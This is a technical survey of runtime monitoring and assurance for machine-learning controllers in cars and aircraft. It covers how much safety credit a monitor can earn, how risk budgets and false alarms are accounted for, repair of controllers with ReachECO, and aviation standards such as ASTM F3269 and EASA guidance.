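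**Conditional safety certificates** contain several guarantees, each with its own demands. For example, a truck's certificate might allow it to follow another truck at 10 metres if the truck in front guarantees to transmit a braking signal within a tenth of a second, and at 30 metres otherwise. Schneider and Trapp show how to specify such certificates and convert them into models that a machine can evaluate while it runs. According to *WAP* (2021), a paper on digital certificates for connected systems, safety experts or an authorised body issue a certificate after a strict manual check of the safety argument. In the factory described in Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a monitor on each machine would collect local evidence and other machines' guarantees, then determine which guarantees its own machine can give.

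*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes **ENTRUST**, a method for software that reconfigures itself. Engineers write a partial GSN argument before deployment, with blanks for evidence that depends on the configuration. They also prove in advance that the model of the controller cannot get stuck and can always reach a safe configuration. After each change, the controller checks the possible configurations, chooses one and fills in the blanks with the new results. Calinescu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and a currency-trading system.

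The underwater vehicle has to take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres. When two of its three sensors deteriorated, the controller switched to the third and slowed the vehicle from 2.8 to 2.1 metres per second. With the original configuration, it would have taken only 7 measurements per 10 metres. If the controller finds no acceptable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle stops. Checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds, but the time grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Calinescu and colleagues have not tested the method in real-world conditions.

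| Approach | What changes | When | Who may act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic assurance cases | Measured assurance or estimated risk | As measurements arrive | People or systems that can intervene in a mission |
| Conditional safety certificates | Which approved guarantee applies | When machines connect, and while they run | The machines, within limits that experts approved beforehand |
| ENTRUST | Evidence for the current configuration | After each reconfiguration | The controller; operators may have to endorse major changes |
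| Framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues | Status and evidence of individual claims | After alarms and system changes | Software for low-impact claims, engineers for high-stakes ones |

### The objection that updates escape human review

If software changes an argument that people have read and a regulator has approved, the argument in use may no longer be the approved one. A faulty sensor or a badly chosen threshold could restore a claim without anyone checking whether it is justified.

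Some decisions are too fast for people to make. ACAS Xu issues an advisory every second, so the switch between the network and the table has to be automatic. Reviewers can examine the switching rule in advance. Changes to the assurance case's claims about the whole fleet are far less urgent.

Conditional certificates answer the objection most directly, because experts have examined every guarantee before a machine can select it. However, the experts have to foresee the situations the machine will encounter. If none of the approved conditions holds, the machine has no guarantee, even if it could operate safely.

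ENTRUST relies more on review afterwards. It stores each version of the argument with its evidence, so auditors can see why the controller chose a configuration. Calinescu and colleagues also suggest that human operators endorse major changes first. Herd and colleagues expect regulators to prefer periodic summaries and records of decisions to a live stream of scores. Such records help people find a bad update, but only after the system has acted on it.

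Abeywickrama and colleagues would automate updates to low-impact claims and keep people in charge of high-stakes ones. This would save reviewers much routine work, but somebody has to decide which claims are low-impact, and a high-stakes claim misclassified as low-impact would miss the review it needed.

A stricter rule would let software withdraw a claim but require a person to restore it. Existing proposals do not require this. In the method of Herd and colleagues, belief recovers automatically after enough quiet frames, and ENTRUST completes a new argument without approval unless its designers require it. For ACAS Xu, the stricter rule would still let the network resume control when the aircraft enters a proven box, because the argument already covers that case. But if BOX-CHECK missed a violation, the claim about the monitor would stay defeated until an engineer found the cause and tested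 the repair.

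## How much safety credit a monitor can earn

Safety credit is the reduction in estimated risk that engineers may claim in an assurance case because a system has a monitor. Suppose a learned controller and its monitor each fail on one demand in a thousand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act to stay safe. Engineers can multiply the two rates, and claim that the whole system fails once in a million demands, only if the controller and monitor fail independently.

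That is only right if the two components fail independently. Like the redundant sensors in fog, they usually do not, because the same cases are hard for both. If 1% of demands occur in heavy rain, and each component fails on a random 10% of those and on no others, both fail on one demand in 10,000, a hundred times the product. In general, the probability that both fail is

$$f_A f_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

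where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the failure probabilities of the controller and the monitor, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ measure how hard each demand is for each of them. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both. As Littlewood and Rushby explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), engineers typically do not know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

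Retraining the controller also causes a problem because it changes which dangerous situations reach the monitor. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a conventional monitor that used a laser scanner to trigger emergency braking. They saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. The table compares two of the versions in heavy traffic.

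| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later controller was safer by itself, but the car as a whole was less safe. The controller had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. An engineer who combined the later controller's crash rate with the monitor's old success rate would have underestimated crashes by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect exists, not that it is common.

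### Monitors that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking how likely the monitor is to have no faults. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody would believe a claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so the same claim about it is at least plausible.

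They call a component perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran. Perfection is a stronger property than having a proof of correctness, because a proof compares software with a written specification, and the specification may be wrong. The argument has four steps:

1. The system is safe on any demand that the controller handles correctly.
2. It is also safe on every demand if the monitor is perfect.
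3. It can therefore fail only if the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect monitor fails every time the controller does.
4. Imperfection is a fixed fact about the monitor's design, so it is no more likely on a hard demand than on an easy one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

With $p_B$ for the probability that the monitor is imperfect,

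$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le f_A \times p_B$$

If the controller fails on one demand in a thousand and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is $10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}$.

A particular monitor either has a fault or does not, so Littlewood and Rushby define $p_B$ by imagining all the monitors that similar teams might have built for the same job with the same methods. $p_B$ is the share of these monitors with at least one fault that could cause a critical failure.

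The two numbers also need different evidence. Engineers can estimate $f_A$ by testing the controller on demands drawn at random from realistic operation, which is feasible down to about $10^{-4}$. Evidence for a small $p_B$ comes from a simple design, formal proof and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ credible. If a final test reveals even one failure, engineers can no longer claim the monitor is perfect and have to replace it.

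### Doubts about the two numbers

Assessors never know $f_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and doubt about one can spread to the other. If the controller fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the monitor's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into a separate term $C$:

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le C + f_A \times p_B$$

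British nuclear regulation has a recommended limit of $10^{-5}$ for claims about common causes, so the example uses that value, and its total becomes $10^{-5} + 10^{-5} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$. Reducing both $f_A$ and $p_B$ to $10^{-4}$ would shrink their product to $10^{-8}$, but the total would still be just over $10^{-5}$. Beyond a certain point, a better monitor earns almost no further credit, and only evidence against shared faults helps.

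Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, multiply the claims and add the doubts, which requires no assumption about how the doubts are related. If assessors are 95% confident that $f_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$. In separate work on two components that may both be imperfect, Littlewood and Povyakalo ask assessors how likely it is that the failures are no worse than independent.

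An 85% confidence level leaves open what happens in the other 15% of cases, which can matter a great deal. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 95% confidence that $f_A$ is below $10^{-5}$ and 95% confidence in a similar claim about the monitor. If the same 5% of doubt covers both claims, and both components are useless when the claims are false, the average failure probability is about 0.05. If the assessors are also certain that the two numbers are no worse than $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$, the bound falls to about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. In this example, ruling out very bad values lowers the bound more than improving the values the assessors expect.

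Zhao and colleagues also replace perfection with quasi-perfection, which means a failure probability below some tiny number $\varepsilon$. They do so because tests cannot separate a perfect monitor from one that fails once in a billion demands. Under cautious assumptions, even an endless series of successful tests may not raise confidence in strict perfection. The new bound is

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le \varepsilon\,(1-p_B) + f_A\,p_B$$

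where $p_B$ is now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect. The controller's failure probability does not reduce the first term, because the monitor's rare failures might all fall on demands that the controller also gets wrong.

Tests can now help, but it takes a great many of them. In one example, $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the assessors already have a favourable view of the development process. The bound on $p_B$ starts at 10%, then falls to 2.5% after 100,000 tests without a failure and to about one in a million after 10 million. So many tests are needed because a monitor that fails slightly more than once in a million demands still has about a 90% chance of passing all 100,000 tests.

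### Which monitors qualify

The check module in the ACAS Xu hybrid compares a few numbers with a stored list of boxes. Engineers could prove that it raises an alarm for every reading inside an unproven box, so it is a good candidate for possible perfection, as are the arithmetic tests that ModelPlex derives from a proof. But the claim about the check module covers only the comparison, not the sensor readings or the speeds that the smaller set of boxes leaves out.

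A monitor with a known miss rate, such as the conformal monitor for test flights, cannot qualify. It is known to be imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is just the controller's own failure probability. The same applies to Terrosi and colleagues' braking monitor, even though it prevented more than half of the crashes. Such monitors can greatly reduce risk, but engineers have to measure the reduction by testing the controller and monitor together, and repeat the tests whenever the controller changes.

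Learned detectors are poor candidates too. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that assurance traditionally requires an almost complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that experts consider this infeasible for machine learning. A learned detector may also fail in the same cases as the controller. The one in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) takes the same inputs as the component it supervises, so an image that misleads one may mislead the other.

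Learned detectors can earn limited safety credit through quasi-perfection. To show with 99% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one violation in 10,000, engineers would need to test it on about 46,000 representative violations without a miss. They could then use $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, but the system's bound could not fall much below that, however good the controller was.

### A guarantee for any controller

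Retraining can undermine a measured success rate, so a guarantee that does not depend on the controller would help. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a guarantee is possible. It considers a gate, a monitor that admits or rejects each action a controller proposes. If the gate rejects an action, the fallback takes over. The paper calls an action bad unless it is certain both to keep the system safe and to leave the fallback able to take over.

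A common design tests each proposal separately and accepts a small error rate, such as a 5% chance of admitting a bad action. Many planners respond to a rejection by proposing something else. If every proposal is bad and the tests err independently, the chance that at least one gets through in ten tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If a monitor's test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 unsafe proposals is 92%. This applies to any controller that repeatedly makes unsafe proposals, whether or not it is malicious. The chance also depends on how the errors are related. For ten proposals, it is 5% if the test always errs on all of them or none, and 50% if its errors never coincide.

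Wan and colleagues calculate the whole set of admitted actions before considering any proposal, and control the probability that the set contains a bad one. For a braking car, the set might be "any deceleration of at least 3 metres per second squared". If that limit is right, the number of commands the controller tries makes no difference. If the car needs at least 4, the set contains bad commands and some controller will choose one. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst controller's chance of executing a bad action equals the chance that the set contains one. Keeping bad actions out of the whole set is therefore necessary and sufficient for an admission guarantee that covers every controller.

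A system can be safe without sound admission, because an action without a safety guarantee may turn out to be harmless. Sound admission is also not enough to make a system safe. Engineers need a pre-deployment proof that covers the fallback, and a rule that no command can bypass the gate. A bypass is easy to create by accident, for example by letting the gate skip its check whenever a neural network reports high confidence. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, warns that networks can be wrong with high confidence, so this exception would let through some of the worst errors.

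With these conditions in place, the probability of a safety violation during a run is at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

$\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the gate's estimated range. $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the gate miscalculates the set of admissible actions at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the probability that the pre-deployment proof does not hold. Engineers can make every $\varepsilon_t$ zero with a fixed calculation that admits only actions that are safe in every state in the estimated range. For example, if the estimated distance to an obstacle is between 28 and 32 metres, the gate admits only commands that are safe at 28 metres.

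The state estimate then carries all the statistical risk, which is easy to underestimate. If a state has 13 components and each has an independent 95% interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time. Calibrating the estimate on runs with one controller does not by itself support a claim about other controllers.

Under this guarantee, a manufacturer can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the safety argument, as long as the gate, the estimate and the fallback stay the same. A worse controller triggers the fallback more often, which reduces performance but not safety. The proof covers a system with one gate, and Wan and colleagues expect that several gates on separate channels would need a new analysis.

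### When safe and unsafe states look alike

No gate can make up for information that the sensors do not provide. Imagine that an obstacle is either 60 metres away, where a car can safely keep its speed, or 30 metres away, where it cannot. Wan and colleagues prove that any gate satisfies

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that the gate admits a bad action at 30 metres, and $\beta$ is the chance that it prevents the car from keeping its speed at 60 metres. The distance $\delta$ measures how well the readings separate the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

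In thick fog, $\delta$ might be zero, in which case a gate that lets the car keep its speed 90% of the time at 60 metres also does so 90% of the time at 30 metres. If the readings differ somewhat and $\delta$ is 0.3, the same gate still allows the bad action, keeping speed at 30 metres, at least 60% of the time. No algorithm can avoid this trade-off, because the proof uses only the readings and the two error rates.

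The car can still be safe. Engineers may be able to prove in advance that no obstacle can be 30 metres away, for example because the road is closed to other traffic. Alternatively, the gate can admit only actions that are safe at both distances, such as slowing down. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over.

### Small risks add up

An error rate that looks negligible for one decision can be large over an hour. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each has a $10^{-6}$ chance of a dangerous error, adding them gives

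$$36{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.036$$

or 3.6% per hour. This is an upper bound. If the errors were independent, the true figure would be 3.5%, and if they came in long bursts, it could be much lower. The most critical aircraft functions have to meet a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, which would leave less than $3 \times 10^{-14}$ for each decision. It is often better to bound the probability of any error during the whole run, as $\Gamma$ does, because that risk then counts only once.

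A risk budget lists every way in which the monitored system can fail and adds up the probabilities:

$$P(\text{accident}) \le a + b + q\,(m + l + r)$$

The table defines each letter and gives invented values for a one-hour trip. In this example, the monitored condition fails on 1% of trips, so $q = 10^{-2}$.

| What goes wrong | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is wrong | $a = 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
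| An unmonitored assumption fails | $b = 2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| The condition fails and the monitor misses it | $m = 10^{-3}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| The monitor notices, but the alarm comes too late | $l = 2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| The alarm is in time, but the fallback fails | $r = 5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| **Total** | | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |

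Without a monitor, the failed condition alone could cause an accident on up to 1% of trips, so the monitor and fallback together earn a lot of credit. But making the monitor ten times better at detecting violations would reduce the total accident risk by only 8%, while halving the fallback's failure rate would reduce it by 23%.

Adding the rows is safe even if the failures are related. Multiplying by $q$ is valid only if $m$ is the miss rate for violations that really occur, and these may be concentrated in conditions where the monitor misses more of them. Suppose the monitor misses one violation in a thousand in clear weather but one in ten in fog, and half of all violations happen in fog. Then $m$ is about 0.05, and the total rises to $6 \times 10^{-4}$.

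The first row also differs from the others because a wrong proof is wrong on every trip of every vehicle, so its $10^{-5}$ is the probability the assessors assign to the proof being wrong, not how often it fails.

Kaczmarek (2026) develops a more detailed budget of this sort. According to Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), the budget uses the monitor's measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and detection delays to bound the risk over a fixed period. Al-Eryani objects that such rates do not describe an attacker who alters the monitor's inputs.

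Adding up the doubts in a large assurance case can produce a useless answer. A hundred claims with 1% doubt each give a total doubt of 100%, even if the system is quite safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found this problem in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing assurance cases, where confidence can quickly drop to zero unless assessors adjust the values by hand. A short budget with a few well-measured rows is more informative, provided it leaves out no real risk.

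### Verifying the monitor's own code

A claim that a monitor may be perfect needs evidence about its code. Littlewood and Rushby describe two ways to get it. Engineers can write a very simple monitor and prove that it meets its requirements, or they can state the requirements in a formal language and use a tool to generate the monitor from them.

R2U2 (the Realizable, Responsive, and Unobtrusive Unit) monitors conditions that extend over time. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* combines it with a statistical analysis tool to supervise a neural network that tracks a centre line. A typical condition might be that the network's position estimate must not differ from the satellite position by more than 2 metres for 30 readings in a row. A simple program can check this by adding one to a counter after each reading over the limit, resetting it to zero after a reading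 within it, and raising an alarm when the counter reaches 30.

Even this program can go wrong. If the counter has eight bits, it can hold numbers only up to 255, and the next bad reading returns it to zero. At ten readings a second, the alarm would stop after about 26 seconds of continuous bad readings, and no shorter test would reveal the fault. The remedy is to stop counting at 30. Engineers can then verify the program in four steps:

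1. State what should always be true: the counter equals the number of consecutive bad readings so far, or 30 if there have been more.
2. Check that this is true at the start, when both numbers are zero.
3. Check that each possible reading, good or bad, keeps it true. It is then true after any sequence of readings, however long.
4. Check that the program raises an alarm exactly when the counter is 30.

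For a general tool such as R2U2, the corresponding proof has to cover every condition that engineers can write, so that they don't need a new proof for each one. Engineers also have to show that the compiled program behaves like the verified one and finishes each check before the next reading arrives. Someone also has to confirm that the condition matches the intended requirement. For example, thirty readings at ten a second span only 2.9 seconds from first to last, which is too short if the requirement was three full seconds.

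### What false alarms cost

Aircraft designers already use simple monitors to supervise complex systems. Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to this arrangement and include the cost of false alarms:

$$\text{risk per hour} \le c_1\,(M_1 + F_A\,p_1) + c_2\,(M_2 + F_B\,p_2)$$

The first half covers missed failures. $c_1$ is the cost of a missed failure, $F_A$ is how often the supervised system fails per hour, and $p_1$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss one. $M_1$ is the rate of missed failures caused by parts that the monitor and the supervised system share, such as a sensor. If $F_A$ is $10^{-5}$ per hour and $p_1$ is $10^{-4}$, their product is $10^{-9}$ per hour, the limit for critical aircraft functions. Rushby points out in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* that demonstrating such a rate by testing alone would take 114,000 years.

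The second half covers false alarms. $c_2$ is the cost of a false alarm, $p_2$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause them, $F_B$ is its false-alarm rate if it does, and $M_2$ again covers shared parts. The supervised system's low failure rate does not reduce this risk, because the monitor can raise a false alarm at any time. If false alarms are costly, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that $p_2$ may have to be as low as $10^{-6}$. Tests that show a low $F_B$ would relax this requirement.

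A monitor with no faults can still raise a harmful alarm if it checks the wrong thing. In May 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while.

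Attempts to prevent false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor tracked the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They argue that monitoring how fuel was distributed among the tanks would have caught the problem earlier, probably without many false alarms.

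On the road, an unnecessary emergency stop may cause a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues left such collisions out of their simulation, but their monitor raised false alerts in 0.4% to 1% of safe time steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. Even a much better monitor, with one false alarm per 100,000 steps, would stop the car unnecessarily about every three hours. If one in a thousand of those stops led to a collision, false alarms would add $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ collisions per hour, more than three times the total risk budget above.

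A limit on false alarms over the whole run is more useful than a limit per check, because false alarms accumulate with every check. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) provides such a limit for monitors that check supermartingale certificates, a type of safety certificate for systems with random behaviour. Engineers choose the probability of a false alarm they can tolerate, and the guarantee covers all sampling times together. It doesn't cover how well the monitor detects real violations, which the paper tests by experiment.

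*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, 2022) proposes three measures that separate these effects: the safety a monitor adds, the danger that remains, and the performance lost. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applies them to a system that uses camera images to land an aircraft. Combining monitors for operating conditions, unusual images and likely network errors added nearly as much safety as the sum of their individual gains. But each extra monitor also rejected more images, and performance fell substantially when the monitor for unusual images rejected foggy ones as a precaution.

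## How designers and regulators justify relying on a monitor

When a verification tool cannot prove a learned controller safe under all conditions, the designers can repair the controller until the proof succeeds, restrict the machine to conditions that the proof covers, monitor whether those conditions hold and keep a fallback ready, or drop the learned component. Designers who choose a monitor should be able to explain why the other three options would be inadequate.

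### Repair, restrict, monitor or drop

Dropping the learned component makes sense when a conventional design works as well. For ACAS Xu, decision diagrams reproduce every advisory in less than 3 megabytes per table, so a neural network with a safety net adds risk for little benefit. A very high alarm rate is another reason to reconsider the learned component. In the model of the taxiing aircraft, the monitor eventually stops almost every run, and an aircraft that keeps stopping may be less useful than one with simpler guidance.

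Restricting a system to certain conditions works well when people can enforce those conditions from outside. Boeing's taxiing network judges the aircraft's heading much less accurately in the dark, so an airport could use a timetable to limit the system to daylight. But restriction can rule out most of a system's intended use. One of the drone proofs at ARCH-COMP covers only a trillionth of the intended starting conditions. If a condition can stop holding partway through a trip, as when a storm darkens the taxiway, the system also needs a monitor.

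A monitor is most useful when the condition usually holds, sensors can detect when it stops holding, and the fallback can take over at that point. In such cases, the machine can use the learned controller's full abilities most of the time.

A successful repair removes the failure, so the machine keeps its learned controller and its full range of operation. The difficulty is finding which decision to change.

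### Repairing a controller with ReachECO

The mistake that causes a crash often happens before the final action. If a car needs 40 metres to stop but starts full braking only 38 metres from an obstacle, it crashes even though every command from then on is the best one available. A repair has to make the car brake earlier.

ReachECO, a method that Kresse and colleagues introduced in 2026, searches backwards for the decision to change. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of boxes, called policy cells, and give one fixed command in each cell. The search has five steps:

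1. Compute, one step at a time, every state that the system could reach.
2. If some of these states could lead to a violation in the next step, try other commands there.
3. If no command helps, go back one step and look for commands that keep the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
4. Choose one command for each cell that resolves all the failures together, staying close to the original controller where possible.
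5. Patch the changed cells and repeat the analysis from the earliest step that the patch affects.

The fourth step is necessary because two failures may require different commands in the same cell. If the solver finds such a conflict, the search goes further back. The method returns either a controller that passes verification or the verdict "unknown". Kresse and colleagues prove that it always ends, and that any controller it returns is safe in the model for the chosen number of steps.

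The patch adds a correction $\Delta_q$ in each repaired cell $q$ and leaves the original controller $\pi_0$ alone everywhere else:

$$\pi'(x) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(x) + \Delta_q & \text{if } x \text{ lies in a repaired cell } q \\ \pi_0(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Retraining is much less selective than repair with ReachECO. In a cruise-control test, Kresse and colleagues specified in advance, for both methods, which states make a collision unavoidable. ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 2 seconds each and changed the command in 8% of cells on average. Retraining the same controllers on their failures also led to a proof, but took about 25 seconds and changed the command in 97% of cells.

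In another test, a simulated car had no unsafe run in 1,000 trials, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps, so the controller failed certification. ReachECO repaired it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The trials could have missed a real fault, because 1,000 clean runs show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of runs are unsafe. The simulated car almost never visited several of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues note that these cells may have caused rare failures, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose. If the bounds were too loose, the repair made the controller easier to prove safe without making it safer.

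ReachECO has so far worked only on systems with few state variables, and the search can take a great deal of computation. With 11 possible commands at each step, there are $11^{11}$ sequences of 11 commands, or about 285 billion. The largest cruise-control test needed searches at least 11 steps deep when Kresse and colleagues did not supply the unavoidable-collision states, so they tried only one alternative command, full braking. Full braking is an obvious choice for a car closing in on the vehicle ahead, but many machines have no command that is such an obvious choice.

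The controllers are also a special type, trained much like neural networks but exactly equivalent to circuits of simple logic operations, which makes their cells easy to find and patch. A conventional network that steers from camera images has no ready-made list of cells.

ReachECO can remove the need for a list of unproven regions, but the repaired controller's proof still depends on a model of the machine's motion and a set of starting states. A monitor may therefore still have to check that the machine behaves like the model.

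### What a justification has to show

A reviewer asked to accept a monitor needs to know which hazard it addresses, what it observes, whether it can fail together with the controller, how fast it reacts, and whether the fallback works. The table lists the answers for an invented version of the emergency brake that uses a radar monitor and full braking as the fallback.

| Question | Designers' answer | What could undermine it |
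|---|---|---|
| Which hazard? | Hitting a stationary vehicle ahead | On the road, people and vehicles also move into the car's path |
| Which condition? | Radar and wheel sensors place the car in a cell with a proof | The proof also assumes certain camera images, which radar cannot check |
| How independent? | The monitor has its own sensor and processor | Both systems share a power supply, or both teams misread the same requirement |
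| How fast? | At 20 metres per second, the alarm comes 48 metres from the obstacle | On a slippery road, the car needs 88 metres |
| Does the fallback work? | Engineers tested braking from every permitted speed | They pressed the brake directly and never tested the switch |

The last row is easy to overlook. Testing the brakes alone shows that the car can stop, but to test the whole fallback mechanism, engineers have to break the monitored condition and let the alarm, the switch and the brakes respond in sequence.

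Running a monitor on a second computer does not by itself make it independent. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company MSBAI, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault that every identical copy contains. Two copies of one neural network would likewise give the same wrong answer. The paper also rejects a learned model's own confidence as an independent check, because that confidence has the same blind spots as the model's output.

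### The aviation standard that gives monitors the most credit

The clearest route to using an unproven controller in an aircraft is F3269, a voluntary ASTM standard titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It applies mainly to unmanned aircraft. Aircraft developers normally rely on design-time assurance, the evidence about requirements, code and tests collected before a component enters service. F3269 allows them to use run-time assurance instead of design-time assurance or together with it.

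The standard requires the usual evidence for the monitor, the switch, the fallback and an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor and fallback use it, but not for the learned controller. The more harm a controller failure could cause, the more rigorously these parts have to be developed. If the controller could cause a fatal crash, the monitor and fallback have to be developed with the rigor required to prevent one. Most of the required evidence therefore concerns parts that are simpler than the learned controller.

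The standard also limits where the aircraft may use the system. For each monitor $j$, designers work out the set of operating points $D_{M_j}$ where they can show that it detects misbehaviour. For each fallback $i$, they work out the set $D_{F_i}$ where they can show that it keeps the aircraft safe. The permitted region is

$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{F_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

If the monitors work from the ground up to 3,000 feet and the fallbacks work only above 500 feet, the system may operate between 500 and 3,000 feet. Taken literally, the formula can overstate this range. At some altitude, the only working monitor might detect navigation errors while the only working fallback handles engine problems. The formula would count that altitude as covered, even though the fallback could not handle navigation errors. Designers should therefore match monitors and fallbacks for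 each hazard.

Designers also have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must detect and handle failures of the monitor and the fallback, and prevent harmful jolts when the system switches controllers.

F3269 warns against using run-time assurance to compensate for a poorly designed controller. However, the warning says "should", which marks a recommendation, and the standard reserves "shall" for requirements, so a developer could ignore the warning and still comply.

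One claimed advantage of the standard is that developers can upgrade a controller after certification with few changes to the approval. This is reasonable if the safety argument holds for any controller. In Terrosi and colleagues' study, however, retraining the controller made a simulated car less safe because the monitor handled the new controller's failures less well. An upgrade can therefore require new tests even if the monitor hasn't changed.

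ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, but a voluntary standard does not bind regulators. The edition states that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions, and that the standard is expected to help fill the gap. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, discusses the thinking behind the revision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing each had a co-author on the paper, but this does not amount to FAA approval of any particular aircraft.

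The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans for future work. It includes no fixed reduction in the evidence required from manufacturers who use a monitor, so they have to justify any reduction for each project.

### European guidance and the unfinished standards

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts with evidence about the learned component, which it calls learning assurance. This includes evidence that the training data represent the intended operation and that the component performs well on cases that were not in the training data.

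A monitor can compensate for gaps in that evidence, but it does not excuse applicants from looking for the evidence first. He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* lists the relevant objectives from EASA's 2021 guidance: applicants should determine whether they have met the objectives for learning assurance and explainability well enough and, if they have not, add measures to reduce the remaining risk. EASA's Guillaume Soudain, quoted in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, says this part of the framework allows for cases in which applicants have difficulty meeting the other objectives.

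The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, the draft describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would take over the role of a human supervisor.

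According to the same post, the draft also proposes lowering the required assurance by one level for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. Adding a monitor would not be enough to qualify, because the reduction depends on the safety benefit to the whole operation.

EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. This first set of specifications would therefore not cover an aircraft controller trained by trial and error.

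In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) said that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the AI, and that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The statement concerns tools that aviation organisations use in their work, so it does not directly justify relying on a monitor in flight. An engineer can take a day to check such a tool's output and can reject it without consequences, whereas a monitor on an aircraft may have a fraction of a second, and if it rejects a command, something else has to fly the aircraft.

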